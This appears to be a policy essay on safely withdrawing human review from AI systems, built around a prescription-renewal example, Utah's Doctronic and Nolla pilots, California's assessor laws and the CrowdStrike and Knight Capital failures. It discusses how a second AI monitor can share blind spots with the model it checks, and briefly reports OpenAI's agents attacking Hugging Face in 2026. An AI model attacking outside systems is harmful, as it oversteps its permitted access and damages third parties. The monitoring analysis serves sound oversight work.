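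Even the best-known proofs depend on assumptions about what surrounds the program. Ghanem gives the example of seL4, the core of an operating system, whose proof relies on its specification and on assumptions about the compiler, the hardware and the startup code. The checker can also be faulty, as was the validator that passed CrowdStrike's disastrous software update in 2024. Proof checkers are still the best certifiers for narrow properties that people can state exactly, and operators should use them for those.

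### Measuring whether a second model is independent

Most judgements about a prescription cannot be written as a formal rule, so an operator may want a second AI model to check the first, as Claude Code's classifier checks the coding agent. A second model helps most when it fails on different cases from the first. Organisations usually try to ensure this by using another team or supplier. A widely used engineering standard for verification requires technical, managerial and financial independence. Ghanem objects that two companies can meet all three conditions and still use the same model, or models trained on much the same data.

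He proposes measuring independence directly. The operator plants mistakes that the first model had no part in and records how many the checking model misses. It then records how many of the first model's own mistakes the checking model misses, and divides one rate by the other:

ρ = miss rate on the first model's mistakes ÷ miss rate on planted mistakes

A ratio of 1 means the two models fail independently. If the ratio is above 1, they tend to fail together, and if it is below 1, the checking model is especially good at catching the first model's mistakes.

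Suppose the renewal service's 10,000 test requests include 1,000 difficult ones, which account for 85 of its 94 wrong conclusions. The checking model misses 5% of the mistakes in ordinary requests and 40% of those in difficult ones. If pharmacists spread planted mistakes evenly over all the requests, the checking model misses 8.5% of them. An operator who assumed independence would expect about eight of the 94 wrong conclusions to get past both models, but about 34 would, so ρ is about 4.3.

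A mistake can get past both models even if they share no training data, because some cases are hard for both. The share of cases in which this happens equals the product of the models' average failure rates plus the covariance between their failure rates across cases, which is positive when both do worse on the same cases. Ghanem argues that shared training increases this covariance further, because a model inclined to make a certain mistake is probably also inclined to overlook it.

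The evidence he cites is mostly about software. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus had five coding agents, running 23 models between them, write 48 versions of the same program, and many versions failed on the same inputs. Letting three versions vote still reduced the average number of failures from about 387 to 131. Nogueira and colleagues combined five programs by majority vote and got less than half of the improvement that independent failures would have produced. Goel and colleagues found that models' errors became more alike as the models became more capable, which suggests that an operator should not expect better models to solve the problem of shared errors.

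Both experiments on program versions are preprints. Ghanem hypothesizes that models that build, defend and test the same software share blind spots across all three jobs, but nobody has yet measured this. The ratio is useful whether or not the hypothesis holds, since it applies to any pair of systems that an operator can test. Ghanem advises recalculating it whenever either model changes and calculating it separately for each kind of mistake, since a checking model could be independent on dosing errors but useless on missing records.

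### What California's outside assessors would certify

An outside assessor can depend on a developer for both money and tools. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and the evaluation organisation METR investigated. *California is deciding who may verify AI*, a news article, reports that METR used about $400,000 in free computing credits from OpenAI and a model from the same family as one that took part in the attack. Neither fact shows that METR got anything wrong. But an assessor that cannot afford to investigate without the developer's help can investigate only as much as the developer allows, and a model from the same family may overlook the same things as the model under investigation.

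California passed two laws on outside assessors in September 2026. Senate Bill 813 creates a category of *independent verification organisations*, auditors that the state recognises as expert in assessing the risks of AI systems and choosing how to measure them. The final text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) gives the state's Government Operations Agency until January 2028 to write the criteria and requires it to convene working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing companies. The Office of Senator Jerry McNerney, the bill's author, calls the framework voluntary and says the law takes effect on 1 January.

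The state would certify the assessor's competence, and the assessor would then judge a system's risks. The law does not require the assessor to declare a system safe, let alone reliable enough to act without review. Developers and operators do not have to hire an assessor.

Under California's Assembly Bill 1405, only registered auditors may sell or conduct audits of the internal controls that an AI system needs to comply with state law, starting in January 2029, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). California already requires that a health insurer's software never deny care on medical grounds without a licensed professional, and an insurer could hire a registered auditor to check that its software complies. The auditor could confirm this without measuring how many of the software's automatic approvals were right.

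The auditor must sign a statement that the audit followed the law's requirements. More usefully, the report must list whatever the auditor could not assess and any serious gaps in the evidence or access. A buyer should read that list first. From an audit of the renewal service without access to hospital records, a buyer would learn little about the patients most at risk.

Under both laws, the company under assessment may pay the assessor. SB 813 allows payment at reasonable market rates but forbids making the payment or its amount depend on the result. Under AB 1405, reasonable pay for an audit is not in itself a conflict of interest. The law also bars auditors from evaluating their own work and from seeking a job with the client during an audit. An earlier version would have stopped them from taking such a job for 12 months after the audit.

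A fixed fee removes the crudest incentive, but the auditor still wants the client to hire it again. An experiment with pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests how much this matters. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan reported in 2013 that auditors chosen and paid by the factories regularly recorded emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. For a random group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund, and had other inspectors recheck some of their readings. These auditors were about 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory complied, and the factories polluted less. Because the researchers made these changes together, we can't tell which one mattered most. California's laws require neither random assignment nor central payment.

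SB 813 also limits how far an audit can protect a company in court. If somebody sues over harm from an AI system, the audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. Under an earlier version, summarised in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), if an approved body had certified the system, courts would have presumed that its developer had taken reasonable care unless the injured person showed otherwise. That would have given developers a strong reason to seek certification, but also to look for the most lenient certifier. The final law avoids this second problem but gives developers less reason to seek certification.

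### What prescribers want

*The Clinician's Veto* (LaRocco, Tan and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 136 American doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants who can prescribe drugs and whose review an AI would replace. Only 23.5% supported letting AI renew low-risk prescriptions for uncomplicated patients without a clinician's approval, and that was the most popular use in the survey. Support was 5% or less for new prescriptions and for renewals of high-risk drugs.

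About two-thirds of respondents (67.4%) would not permit AI prescribing unless the system escalated cases when its calibrated confidence fell below a threshold. Respondents also compared two escalating systems with one that never escalated, on a five-point scale from much worse to much better. They rated the calibrated system 3.71 for safety and the uncalibrated one 2.06, so they considered a system that escalates the wrong cases more dangerous than one that never escalates. They may have reasoned that clinicians relax when they expect the system to flag the hard cases, though the survey did not collect their reasons.

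Respondents disagreed about who should set the threshold, which is already disputed in Utah's trial of AI prescription renewals. No single option won a majority. Only 5.3% chose the AI company, while 59.5% chose some form of outside oversight, such as a regulator, an independent clinical board or a body that includes patients.

The survey described a patient who had a serious reaction to a drug that an AI had prescribed, and respondents rated five parties' responsibility for the harm from 0 to 5. On average, they held the AI company, the regulator and the health system more responsible than the clinician and the patient, whether or not the AI had escalated the case. The gap was smallest when the AI had escalated with low confidence and the clinician had agreed with its choice. LaRocco and colleagues conclude that clinicians accept more responsibility when they know about the uncertainty and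 can make a real decision.

That comparison probably understates how responsible respondents thought clinicians were, because it averages the clinician's rating with the patient's, which was the lowest in every scenario. When the AI had not escalated, respondents blamed the organisations slightly more (0.29 points) if the AI had been highly confident than if it had been unsure. This fits the idea that certifying a confidently wrong label is a failure in its own right.

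Most respondents worked for one university hospital system, and clinicians have an obvious interest in placing liability elsewhere. Their reluctance to let the AI company set the threshold is still easy to defend, because it fits what happened at Boeing. They preferred outside oversight, but that does not settle who would do the testing or who would pay for it.

For the renewal service, a board of pharmacists and patients with no share in the savings could set the threshold. The developer would hand over its test results, and an assessor chosen by the board would repeat the calibration test on local requests that the developer had never seen. The service would pay a fixed fee for this test into a fund that the board controls. It would also compensate patients harmed by unreviewed renewals without making them prove negligence, so that it bears the $2,000 cost of a mistake. The board's certificate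 should state the software version, the drugs and patients it covers, the highest error rate it allows and its expiry date.

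## Withdrawing review in stages

Even a well-tested system will meet cases in use that its test did not include, so an operator should not end all review as soon as the system is certified. Operators usually withdraw review in four stages and require evidence before each one.

1. The system runs without effect. Pharmacists decide every renewal as before, and the service processes the same requests, but nobody sees or acts on its conclusions.
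2. The service proposes renewals, and a pharmacist reviews every one before it goes out.
3. The service sends the renewals it has settled, and a pharmacist reviews every one soon afterwards.
4. Pharmacists review only a sample.

The first stage is worth running even though patients gain nothing from it. It provides some of the best evidence, because pharmacists have to reach their own conclusions without seeing the service's. In the second stage they see its answer and may accept it out of automation bias, so agreement can rise even if the service has not improved.

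The system begins acting automatically in the third stage, so patients no longer wait, but the operator still pays $5 for every review. In the fourth stage, the operator reviews only a tenth of the 80,000 settled renewals, which cuts the annual cost from $400,000 to $40,000. The operator therefore has a financial reason to hurry through the third stage, the only one in which somebody checks every automatic action.

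### Doctronic's pilot in Utah

The closest real counterpart to the renewal service is in Utah. A Utah Department of Commerce press release, *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (6 January 2026), described the first state-approved American programme to let an AI system take part in decisions about renewing prescriptions. Doctronic is a health company whose chatbot answers medical questions. Under a 2024 law, Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy and the agency that regulates a profession can jointly waive particular state rules for one company for a limited time.

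The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025 even though it is titled a draft, describes how a prescription renewal works. The patient proves her identity and photographs her pill bottle or its label. The AI compares the photograph with Surescripts, a national database of prescriptions, and escalates the case if it finds a newer prescription with a different dose. It then asks about side effects, other drugs, allergies and recent illnesses, and either recommends a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days or passes the case to a physician. It may not start a new drug or change a dose. Patients and pharmacists can ask for a physician at any point.

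Doctronic's list contained about 190 drugs. In a memo of 6 May, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (2026) wrote that the list excluded controlled substances, injectables, short courses of antibiotics and drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. However, the list included apixaban and rivaroxaban, which prevent blood clots but can cause dangerous bleeding, and the memo proposed that Doctronic have current laboratory results on file before renewing them. It also proposed asking patients about bleeding before each renewal and referring any worrying answer to a physician. The state has since removed two drugs from the list, flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats, and butalbital, an ingredient in a headache remedy.

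The agreement sets out three phases. For the first 250 patients, physicians review every decision before a renewal reaches the pharmacy. For the next 1,000 patients, the AI sends renewals itself and physicians review every decision afterwards. After that, they review 5% to 10% of renewals each month.

HLTH (2026) and Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* both reported that physicians would check only 10% of cases in the second phase. This differs from the agreement, which is the better authority. The difference matters because, if 1% of renewals were wrong and reviewers noticed every mistake, a full review of 1,000 renewals would find about ten mistakes, but a 10% sample would find about one.

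Utah later changed the condition for leaving the first phase. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the pilot could previously advance after 250 prescriptions in total. Now each group of medications advances separately, after 250 prescriptions in that group, and the office must still approve the move. The new condition is better because 250 prescriptions in total might have included only five for blood thinners, and five correct renewals would be almost no evidence that the AI handles them safely.

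The agreement doesn't include a trial stage in which the AI's decisions have no effect. In its application, Doctronic instead relied on its own study of 500 telehealth consultations, in which the AI's leading diagnosis matched the clinician's in 81% of cases, but diagnosis is a different task from renewal. Eric Bressman, a physician at the University of Pennsylvania, told KSL that Utah should have demanded data on renewals before the launch. Doctronic could have supplied some by running its system on past requests, at no risk to patients.

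The agreement also lists benchmarks for each phase, such as how often physicians agree with the AI, but sets no passing score for them. A state official who wants the pilot to advance can therefore see a result of 91% and then decide that 91% is good enough.

### What 91% and 97% measure

In May 2026, Utah published results from the pilot's first five months. Fierce Healthcare reported that the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the first physician agreed with 91% of those recommendations. When the first physician wanted more information, a second physician reviewed the case. At least one of the two found the renewal appropriate in 97% of cases. The AI did not recommend renewal in the other 28% of all cases, and physicians judged 69% of its clinical escalations to be right and the rest overly cautious.

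For 1,000 requests, the percentages would work out roughly as follows, if all the escalations were clinical.

| What happened | Requests |
|---|---|
| AI recommended renewal and the first physician agreed | 655 |
| AI recommended renewal and only the second physician agreed | 43 |
| AI recommended renewal and neither physician agreed | 22 |
| AI escalated and the physician thought it was right to | 193 |
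| AI escalated and the physician thought it overly cautious | 87 |

The 91% figure estimates how often one physician would approve the AI's recommendation straight away. It is the right figure for judging how much work prior review will involve, or how the AI compares with ordinary practice, where a single physician usually decides. The 97% figure estimates how often at least one of two physicians would accept the recommendation, which helps distinguish one physician's caution from an objection that both share.

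The second review could only raise the figure, because it covered only the cases the first physician had not approved. If a second physician had also checked the 655 approvals and objected to 5% of them, both physicians would have approved only about 86% of the AI's recommendations. To measure how much physicians disagree, an operator should also send a random share of the approvals for a second opinion.

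When a physician disagrees with the AI, the AI may still be right. A physician who asks for a recent blood test may find that the result is normal and the renewal was correct. Physicians also make mistakes and vary in how much risk they accept, so two of them can reasonably reach different answers about the same patient. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy reported in an earlier update, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, that Doctronic had rated its disagreements with physicians by medical risk, and that none exceeded "minor-to-moderate risk".

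Agreement doesn't prove that the AI was right either. The physicians judged each renewal on the information the AI had gathered, and they worked for Doctronic. The office acknowledges in its memo that Surescripts records which drugs a patient received, but not laboratory results, hospital discharge notes or new diagnoses. A physician missing the same information as the AI can approve the same dangerous dose, and the case will count towards the 91%.

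So none of these percentages is an error rate. To estimate one, the state could obtain the full medical records of a random sample of patients and ask outside physicians what they would have done. That would be slow and expensive, but a few hundred such cases would be better evidence than thousands of approvals based on the AI's own notes.

Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more of the cases it had escalated too cautiously. This may well help patients, but it also lowers the threshold for approval, and the added approvals would come from cases the system had classed as doubtful. The count of reviewed cases should therefore restart after such a change.

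### The licensing board's objection

On 20 April 2026, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the pilot immediately. Its members had learned of the agreement only after the system went live. They argued that every refill requires a clinical reassessment because doses need adjusting and side effects and interactions can develop. Without one, they said, patients may stay on outdated treatment for months or years.

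The state refused the next day. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), officials pointed out that a physician still reviewed every renewal before it reached a pharmacy. They added that several medical professionals had vetted the plan before launch, that the board's role was advisory, and that the state could change or cancel the pilot if it missed its safety benchmarks. They also invited the board to examine the data as it came in. In Axios' *Utah medical licensing board urges state to suspend AI prescriptions* (2026), Doctronic said it was following the process as designed.

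The state's main answer holds only during the first phase. The pilot is meant to lead to refills without a physician's assessment, which is what the board objected to. Public Citizen (2026), a consumer group, backed the call for suspension, and the American College of Physicians (2026) urged the board to press for strong safeguards.

One drawback is hard to measure and would not show up in agreement rates. Stanford Law School's *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) notes that physicians use an expiring prescription to bring patients in for check-ups on other problems. A patient could receive the right blood pressure tablets from Doctronic and miss the visit at which a doctor would have found her diabetes. The agreement limits how many times a patient can renew before seeing a clinician, which should reduce the problem.

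In its May memo, the office recommended that Doctronic encourage patients to share their medical record or, failing that, accept a free telehealth appointment, and note the reason if a patient declines the first option or both. The office had considered requiring one or the other before Doctronic could renew a prescription, but feared this would limit access for people who have no regular doctor, about 22% of Utah adults by one estimate. It also argued that ordinary renewals often get little scrutiny, since doctors work through queues of requests and Utah pharmacists may already dispense an emergency refill from the pharmacy's own file.

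That comparison is fair, but it has limits, as the office conceded. A pharmacist may know the patient, and an emergency doctor can examine her. An up-to-date record also matters most in treating long-term illness, which is what Doctronic handles. The office justified the weaker requirement partly by the physician review in the first phase, so it should reconsider that requirement before any group of drugs leaves the phase.

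The memo also objected to Doctronic's terms of service, which denied liability for malpractice and capped damages at the greater of $200 or six months' fees. The office proposed removing both terms for renewals under the pilot. It now requires companies in its prescribing pilots to carry malpractice insurance that covers AI or to insure themselves.

### Federal silence and outside evaluators

Utah can waive only its own rules. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical software, and some experts think that includes Doctronic's. Doctronic regards its AI as part of the practice of medicine, which states regulate. Its executives would not tell KSL whether they had sought the FDA's permission. An FDA spokesperson said only that the agency had authorised no AI chatbots and wanted to encourage innovation while keeping safety central. KSL reported that the agency planned a hands-off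 approach. So no federal regulator has required Doctronic to pass a trial like the one IDx-DR passed before it screened patients' eyes.

The state has gradually added checks of its own. The Stanford summary, from March, found no plans for independent evaluation. The Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy later began an independent review of Doctronic's results and set up a working group with the licensing board. Utah added outside evaluators on 5 October (Stevens, 2026, *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*). Evaluators approved by the office will vet new proposals on clinical and technical grounds. This answers part of the board's complaint, though vetting a plan before launch is different from rechecking the decisions the system makes afterwards.

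About seven months after launch, Doctronic was still in its first phase. Its 12-month agreement expired in late October 2026. The office can extend the agreement, but its FAQ on 24 October still described any continuation as a decision the office had to make.

### How many clean cases are enough

Suppose reviewers check 250 renewals and find no mistakes. The true error rate could still be above zero, because a system that is wrong once in 500 cases would usually get through 250 without an error. If the error rate is p, the chance that n independent cases are all right is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest error rate that would still produce a clean run at least 5% of the time is roughly

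3/n

If reviewers find no errors in n cases, the 95% upper limit on the error rate is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. If reviewers notice only a share d of errors, the limit rises to about 3/(n × d), because 3/n then limits only the rate of errors they would notice.

| Clean cases | Upper limit if reviewers notice every error | Upper limit if they notice half |
|---|---|---|
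| 100 | 3% | 6% |
| 250 | 1.2% | 2.4% |
| 1,200 | 0.25% | 0.5% |
| 2,400 | 0.125% | 0.25% |

The renewal service may act without review when it is at least 99.75% certain, which allows an error rate of 0.25%. To support that figure, reviewers must check about 1,200 cases and find no errors, assuming they catch every error, or about 2,400 if they miss half. After 250 cases with no errors found, the expected harm could still be as high as $24 a renewal, nearly five times the cost of a review.

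Starting the third stage after 250 cases can still be reasonable. If the error rate were 1.2%, about 12 of the next 1,000 renewals would be wrong, and pharmacists who reviewed them promptly might stop some before the patients collected their tablets. If all 1,250 cases were free of errors, the upper limit on the error rate would fall to 0.24%. Doctronic's original plan to review 1,250 patients was therefore about the right size for moving to reviewing only samples at the renewal service's standard, provided that the reviewers noticed every error and nobody changed the system in the meantime.

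Requiring an error-free run of 1,200 cases would fail a service with a true error rate of 0.1%, well within the standard, about 70% of the time. The operator can instead decide in advance to allow one error and review about 1,900 cases, which supports the same 0.25% limit. If an error turns up at case 900, the operator must not explain it away and keep counting.

The cases must also be reasonably independent. Doctronic says that many patients come back almost at once to renew a second or third drug. If the AI misses one patient's kidney disease, it may get all three of her renewals wrong. If she has no kidney disease, three correct renewals are little more evidence than one. An operator should therefore count patients, as Doctronic's agreement did, as well as prescriptions.

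Like the guarantee from the earlier threshold test, the 3/n limit applies only to the average. Utah's move to counting by medication group partly addresses this. The agreement's drug list has at least nine classes, so if the groups match them, the AI will need at least 2,250 prescriptions before all its drugs can leave the first phase. The limit for each group would still be 1.2%, and patients who have just left hospital could be a small, badly served minority in every group.

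### Nolla Health's 95% test

The three pilots Utah announced on 5 October have clearer conditions. August AI will renew existing prescriptions, and Expect Fitness will plan pelvic floor exercises for women. Nolla Health's app goes further than Doctronic's, because it can issue a first prescription. It scores a patient's acne from facial photographs, combines the score with the patient's medical history and chooses a treatment. According to HealthDay (2026), it may prescribe only eight medicines, all applied to the skin.

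For the first 100 patients in Nolla's Utah pilot, a physician reviews the AI's prescriptions before they are sent. For the next 400, the AI sends prescriptions itself and a physician reviews them weekly. After that, a physician checks at least 10% each month. Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026), a law firm's account, differs on the first phase, reporting two physicians rather than one. Nolla met with the licensing board before the state approved the pilot, and a physician chosen by the board will oversee the reviews.

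Nolla can advance only if its prescriptions agree with the reviewing physicians' decisions at least 95% of the time and it misses no "hard stops", cases in which the patient does not qualify for the drug and a physician has to take over. The state must also approve each advance. HealthDay reports that August AI and Expect Fitness need that approval in writing.

Setting a pass mark before results exist clearly improves on Doctronic's agreement, but the mark needs an exact definition of physician agreement. Doctronic's first results would fail a 95% test if only the first physician's opinion counted, and pass it if approval from either of two physicians was enough. If two physicians review Nolla's first prescriptions, the state should count agreement only when both approve.

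With five disagreements among 100 patients, Nolla would pass, but the true rate of disagreement could be as high as about 10%. That may be good enough for acne creams, whose most likely side effects, according to Nolla's chief executive, are redness, dryness and peeling. If a wrong prescription did $50 of harm on average and a review cost $5, the app could act at 90% certainty under the threshold formula. The same test would be far too weak for blood thinners. The number of cases to review should depend on the harm a mistake would do, so Utah should not treat Nolla's 100 patients as a model for riskier drugs.

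How strict the hard-stop condition is depends on how many patients should trigger a hard stop. If only ten of the first 100 should, catching all ten is consistent with missing as many as 26% of such patients in the long run.

### Rare severe harms

Counting ordinary cases is a poor way to measure the harms that matter most. In the earlier example, one wrong renewal in 1,000 kills the patient. At an error rate of 0.1%, that is one death per million renewals. To confirm that rate by counting, the service would need about three million renewals without a death, which would take more than 37 years. A pilot with a few hundred patients will almost certainly report no deaths, whether or not the system is safe enough to expand.

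About three months into Doctronic's pilot, Utah had received no reports of serious safety incidents. This is reassuring only about common and obvious failures. Doctronic has to report any harm it learns of, but a patient in hospital with a bleeding ulcer may not connect it with a renewal, or may be too ill to tell the company. Regular checks of patients' hospital and insurance records would find more of these cases than waiting for complaints.

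The simplest protection is to keep drugs with rare but severe risks in the prior-review stage, however good the average results are. When choosing pilots, Utah's office is similarly less willing to test a use as the possible harm becomes greater and harder to undo.

If an operator wants to automate renewals of such a drug, it can test the system directly on the dangerous cases. Suppose one in 500 patients who request a blood thinner has signs of internal bleeding. A run of 1,200 ordinary requests would include only two or three such patients, but the operator could write 300 simulated requests from them. If the system escalated all 300, its miss rate by the rule of three would be at most 1%. Since these patients make up one request in 500, the system would wrongly renew the drug for a bleeding patient at most about once in 50,000 requests. Showing the same thing with ordinary requests would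 take 150,000 of them without a wrongful renewal.

That estimate is reliable only if the figure of one in 500 is accurate and the simulated patients are realistic. Doctors who treat internal bleeding should write the simulated patients from real cases, in the words patients use. Someone with a bleeding ulcer may mention only that she has been tired, and a test in which every patient reports black stools would not show whether the system catches cases like hers. The simulations should also include people who try to deceive the system. An outside security test of Doctronic found possible weaknesses under deliberate misuse, although the state concluded that Doctronic's safeguards made harm to typical users unlikely.

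## Limiting the damage and taking the permission back

Even if an operator withdraws review carefully, the system will eventually make an error nobody tested for. The harm then depends largely on how many cases it handles before someone stops it. A tired pharmacist who misreads one dose will probably read the next one correctly, and her colleague is unlikely to make the same mistake. But a wrong line in a dosing table results in the wrong dose for every patient it matches until someone corrects it.

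The number of wrong cases from such a fault is roughly

matching cases per day × days until someone stops it

An excellent error rate over the previous year does not reduce the number of patients a new fault affects before someone notices it. Suppose the renewal service has grown to settle 100,000 renewals a year, about 274 a day, and an update halves the dose of a tablet that appears in 30 of those daily renewals. The fault will have affected 30 patients if someone notices it after a day, and about 900 if nobody notices for a month.

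Because the system repeats the same error, an operator who finds the fault can correct it everywhere at once and search the records for every patient who received the wrong dose. The operator couldn't search for a pharmacist's lapses this way because they leave no such pattern.

### CrowdStrike's faulty update

CrowdStrike's Falcon software watches computers for signs of an attack. The sensor installed on each machine runs partly in the kernel, the core of the Windows operating system, where an error can crash the whole computer. CrowdStrike sends the sensor small configuration files that describe new attack techniques. It released 10 to 12 of these a day in 2024, according to the House Committee on Homeland Security's *Committee Examines CrowdStrike Processes in First Congressional Hearing* (2024).

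CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the fault to February 2024, when the company introduced a type of detection rule with 21 fields. The sensor's code supplied values for only 20. Nobody noticed, partly because the 21st field held a wildcard, which matches anything, in the tests and the first releases, so the sensor never tried to read the missing value. On 19 July, a new file required a specific match in the 21st field. The sensor tried to read a 21st value from a list of 20, and Windows crashed.

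An automated program called the Content Validator had passed the file after comparing it with the written definition, which specified 21 fields, but not with what the sensor actually supplied. CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024) gives three reasons for releasing the file: a successful test in March, earlier releases that had worked, and "trust in the checks performed in the Content Validator". In effect, the validator had certified the file as a settled conclusion. In *Testimony of Adam Meyers* (2024), Meyers told Congress on CrowdStrike's behalf that the company had used these checks for a decade. Their success over that decade was weak evidence about a kind of mismatch that had never come up before. Meyers also said that AI had made no decision in the process, so ordinary software that follows fixed rules can fail this way too.

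CrowdStrike sent the file to all customers at once at 04:09 UTC and withdrew it 78 minutes later, at 05:27. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimated that the update affected 8.5 million Windows devices, fewer than 1% of all Windows machines. Many of the affected devices belonged to organisations that run essential services. Airlines cancelled 3,000 flights and delayed 11,800 more, hospitals cancelled operations, and the outage disrupted emergency call centres, according to PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Grill CrowdStrike on IT Outage and Cybersecurity Gaps*.

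CrowdStrike withdrew the faulty file in little more than an hour, but this did not repair the machines that had already crashed. Some kept crashing before they could download the corrected version, so staff had to delete the faulty file by hand, and on encrypted computers they might first need a recovery key. About 99% of sensors were back online by 29 July, ten days after the fault.

CrowdStrike then made the sensor check that a value exists before reading it, added checks to the validator and began testing every new rule before release. It hired two outside companies to review its code and procedures, and let customers choose when to receive configuration files. It started sending each file to a small group of machines first and to the rest only if no problems appeared. CrowdStrike's *One Year Later* (2025) adds that the sensor can now detect repeated crashes and switch itself to a safe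 mode.

Before the outage, CrowdStrike released new sensor code in stages, and customers could stay one or two versions behind. Configuration files skipped those stages because they were meant to counter new threats quickly. Cloudflare, whose network carries traffic for many websites, had a similar gap. InfoQ (2026) attributes Cloudflare's outages in late 2025 to configuration changes that spread across hundreds of data centres almost instantly, while its software releases went out in stages. Cloudflare has since built a tool that releases configuration changes gradually and reverses them automatically if something goes wrong. Microsoft's *The Windows Resiliency Initiative* (2025) requires security companies in its partner programme to release updates gradually and monitor the results. Any operator should apply the same limits to everything that can change how its system behaves, including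 a dosing table or the written instructions given to a language model.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital was a broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in American listed shares. On 1 August 2012, it lost more than $460 million because of a fault in its order router, the software that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to market. These details come from the US securities regulator's order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (SEC, 2013), which Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings.

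Knight had stopped using one of the router's functions, Power Peg, in 2003 but left the code on its servers. The function counted the shares bought or sold so that it would stop once it had filled an order. In 2005 Knight moved the counting elsewhere and did not retest Power Peg, which would no longer stop when an order was filled. In 2012 Knight wrote new code to replace it and reused the setting that had once turned Power Peg on. A technician failed to copy the new code to one of the eight servers. When orders with that setting reached the eighth server, Power Peg started and kept trading.

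The server turned 212 small customer orders into roughly 4 million trades in about 45 minutes, or almost 1,500 a second. Knight ended up with unwanted positions worth about $6.65 billion in 154 stocks.

Knight had received a warning before the market opened at 9:30. From 8:01 that morning, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that named the router and reported the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally did not read them.

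Knight also lacked limits that would have stopped the router. Nothing compared the orders leaving the router with the orders that had entered it. The account where the unwanted shares accumulated had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected it to anything that could block orders. The main risk monitor relied on a person to notice problems, did not display the limits, and fell behind when trading was heavy. Senior staff saw the positions growing when the market opened but had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect.

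Knight's positions grew by about $2.5 million a second on average, so a working $2 million limit would have tripped almost immediately. Even a $200 million limit would have stopped the router in less than a minute and a half. With that limit, Knight would have lost about $14 million if losses grew in proportion to the positions.

While the router was still trading, staff removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked. That activated Power Peg on those servers as well and made the problem worse.

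Knight's chief executive had signed the firm's annual certification of its risk controls in March 2012, after eight senior employees signed supporting statements. The reviews behind the certification had never covered what would happen if the router malfunctioned. Knight later agreed to pay a $12 million penalty (SEC, 2013) and to hire an independent consultant to examine its controls.

### Five limits and what they cost

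Both companies could have limited how far a fault would spread, even without being able to list every possible fault in advance. The settings below are examples for the renewal service.

| Limit | Setting | Cost in speed |
|---|---|---|
| Small first batch | After any change, the new version handles a tenth of renewals for three days, and pharmacists check each one | Most patients get the improvement three days later |
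| Caps on number and value | At most 400 orders a day, one per request, each for no more than 90 days' supply and $500 of medicine | Some requests wait on unusually busy days, and expensive ones wait for a pharmacist |
| Waiting period | Pharmacies receive each order 24 hours after the service decides | One day per renewal |
| Tested undo | Staff practise recalling 50 dummy orders twice a year | A few hours of staff time |
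| Independent stop | A person can block all orders at the pharmacies' end | None until someone uses it, and then every request waits for a pharmacist |

A first batch protects people only if it includes the cases that the change affects. Knight installed its code in stages over several days, but the trading programme that used it did not begin until 1 August, so the earlier stages could not reveal the fault. The renewal service's first batch would contain about 82 requests. If all were handled correctly, the rule of three would put the error rate below about 3.7%. A batch of that size is enough to expose a fault that spoils one renewal in ten, but it would probably miss a fault that affects only a rarely used drug. The operator should add requests for every drug the change affects.

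If CrowdStrike had sent the file to 1% of machines first, it might have crashed 85,000 computers instead of 8.5 million. But customers who wait for an update lack the latest information about threats, as Meyers points out in TechTarget's *CrowdStrike exec apologizes to Congress, shares updates*. The right delay depends on how soon a fault would appear. Machines crashed soon after loading this file, so even a short pause after the first batch would probably have been enough. A wrong dose may take weeks to cause symptoms, so the renewal service has to rely on pharmacists' checks instead of waiting for patients to fall ill.

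Caps work best against a system that does too much. At Knight, a rule that the router could not trade more shares than customers had ordered would have caught the fault even if no one knew its cause. A cap of 400 orders a day would not catch a service that sends its usual 274 orders with half of them at the wrong dose. The operator could also cap the number of patients whose dose differs from their last prescription, and that cap should be zero for a service that may only renew prescriptions at the same dose.

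A waiting period is useful only if someone or something checks the decision during it. The service could text each patient the drug and dose and let her object before the order goes out, while a separate program compares the day's orders with the requests. If the service opens requests ten days before the tablets run out, a one-day delay does no harm. Knight could not have held its customers' orders overnight, but software can compare outgoing orders with incoming ones in a fraction of a second.

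Undoing an action takes practice because stopping the system, restoring the old version and repairing the damage are separate jobs. CrowdStrike did the first two in 78 minutes, but the repairs took days. Knight's attempt to restore the old version spread the fault. For the renewal service, a drill should measure how many orders staff can recall before patients collect the tablets, and how long staff take to telephone the patients who already have them.

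The stop belongs at the pharmacies' end because it has to work even when the service itself is overloaded or malfunctioning. Automatic stops inside a product, such as Claude Code's return to manual approval after repeated blocks, are also useful, but an operator cannot rely on a failed component to detect its own failure.

### How quickly an audit would notice

These limits provide time, which somebody has to use to look for errors. Suppose auditors check a random 10% of the service's 8,333 monthly renewals, the same share as in Utah's pilots, and stop the service when they find a fourth error in a month. Checking about 833 cases would cost roughly $4,200 a month.

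If auditors find m errors in an average month, the chance that they find at least four in a given month is approximately

1 − e^(−m) × (1 + m + m²/2 + m³/6)

At an error rate of 0.1%, m is 0.83. If the rate rises to 0.5%, m rises to 4.17, or to 2.08 if the auditors notice only half of the errors.

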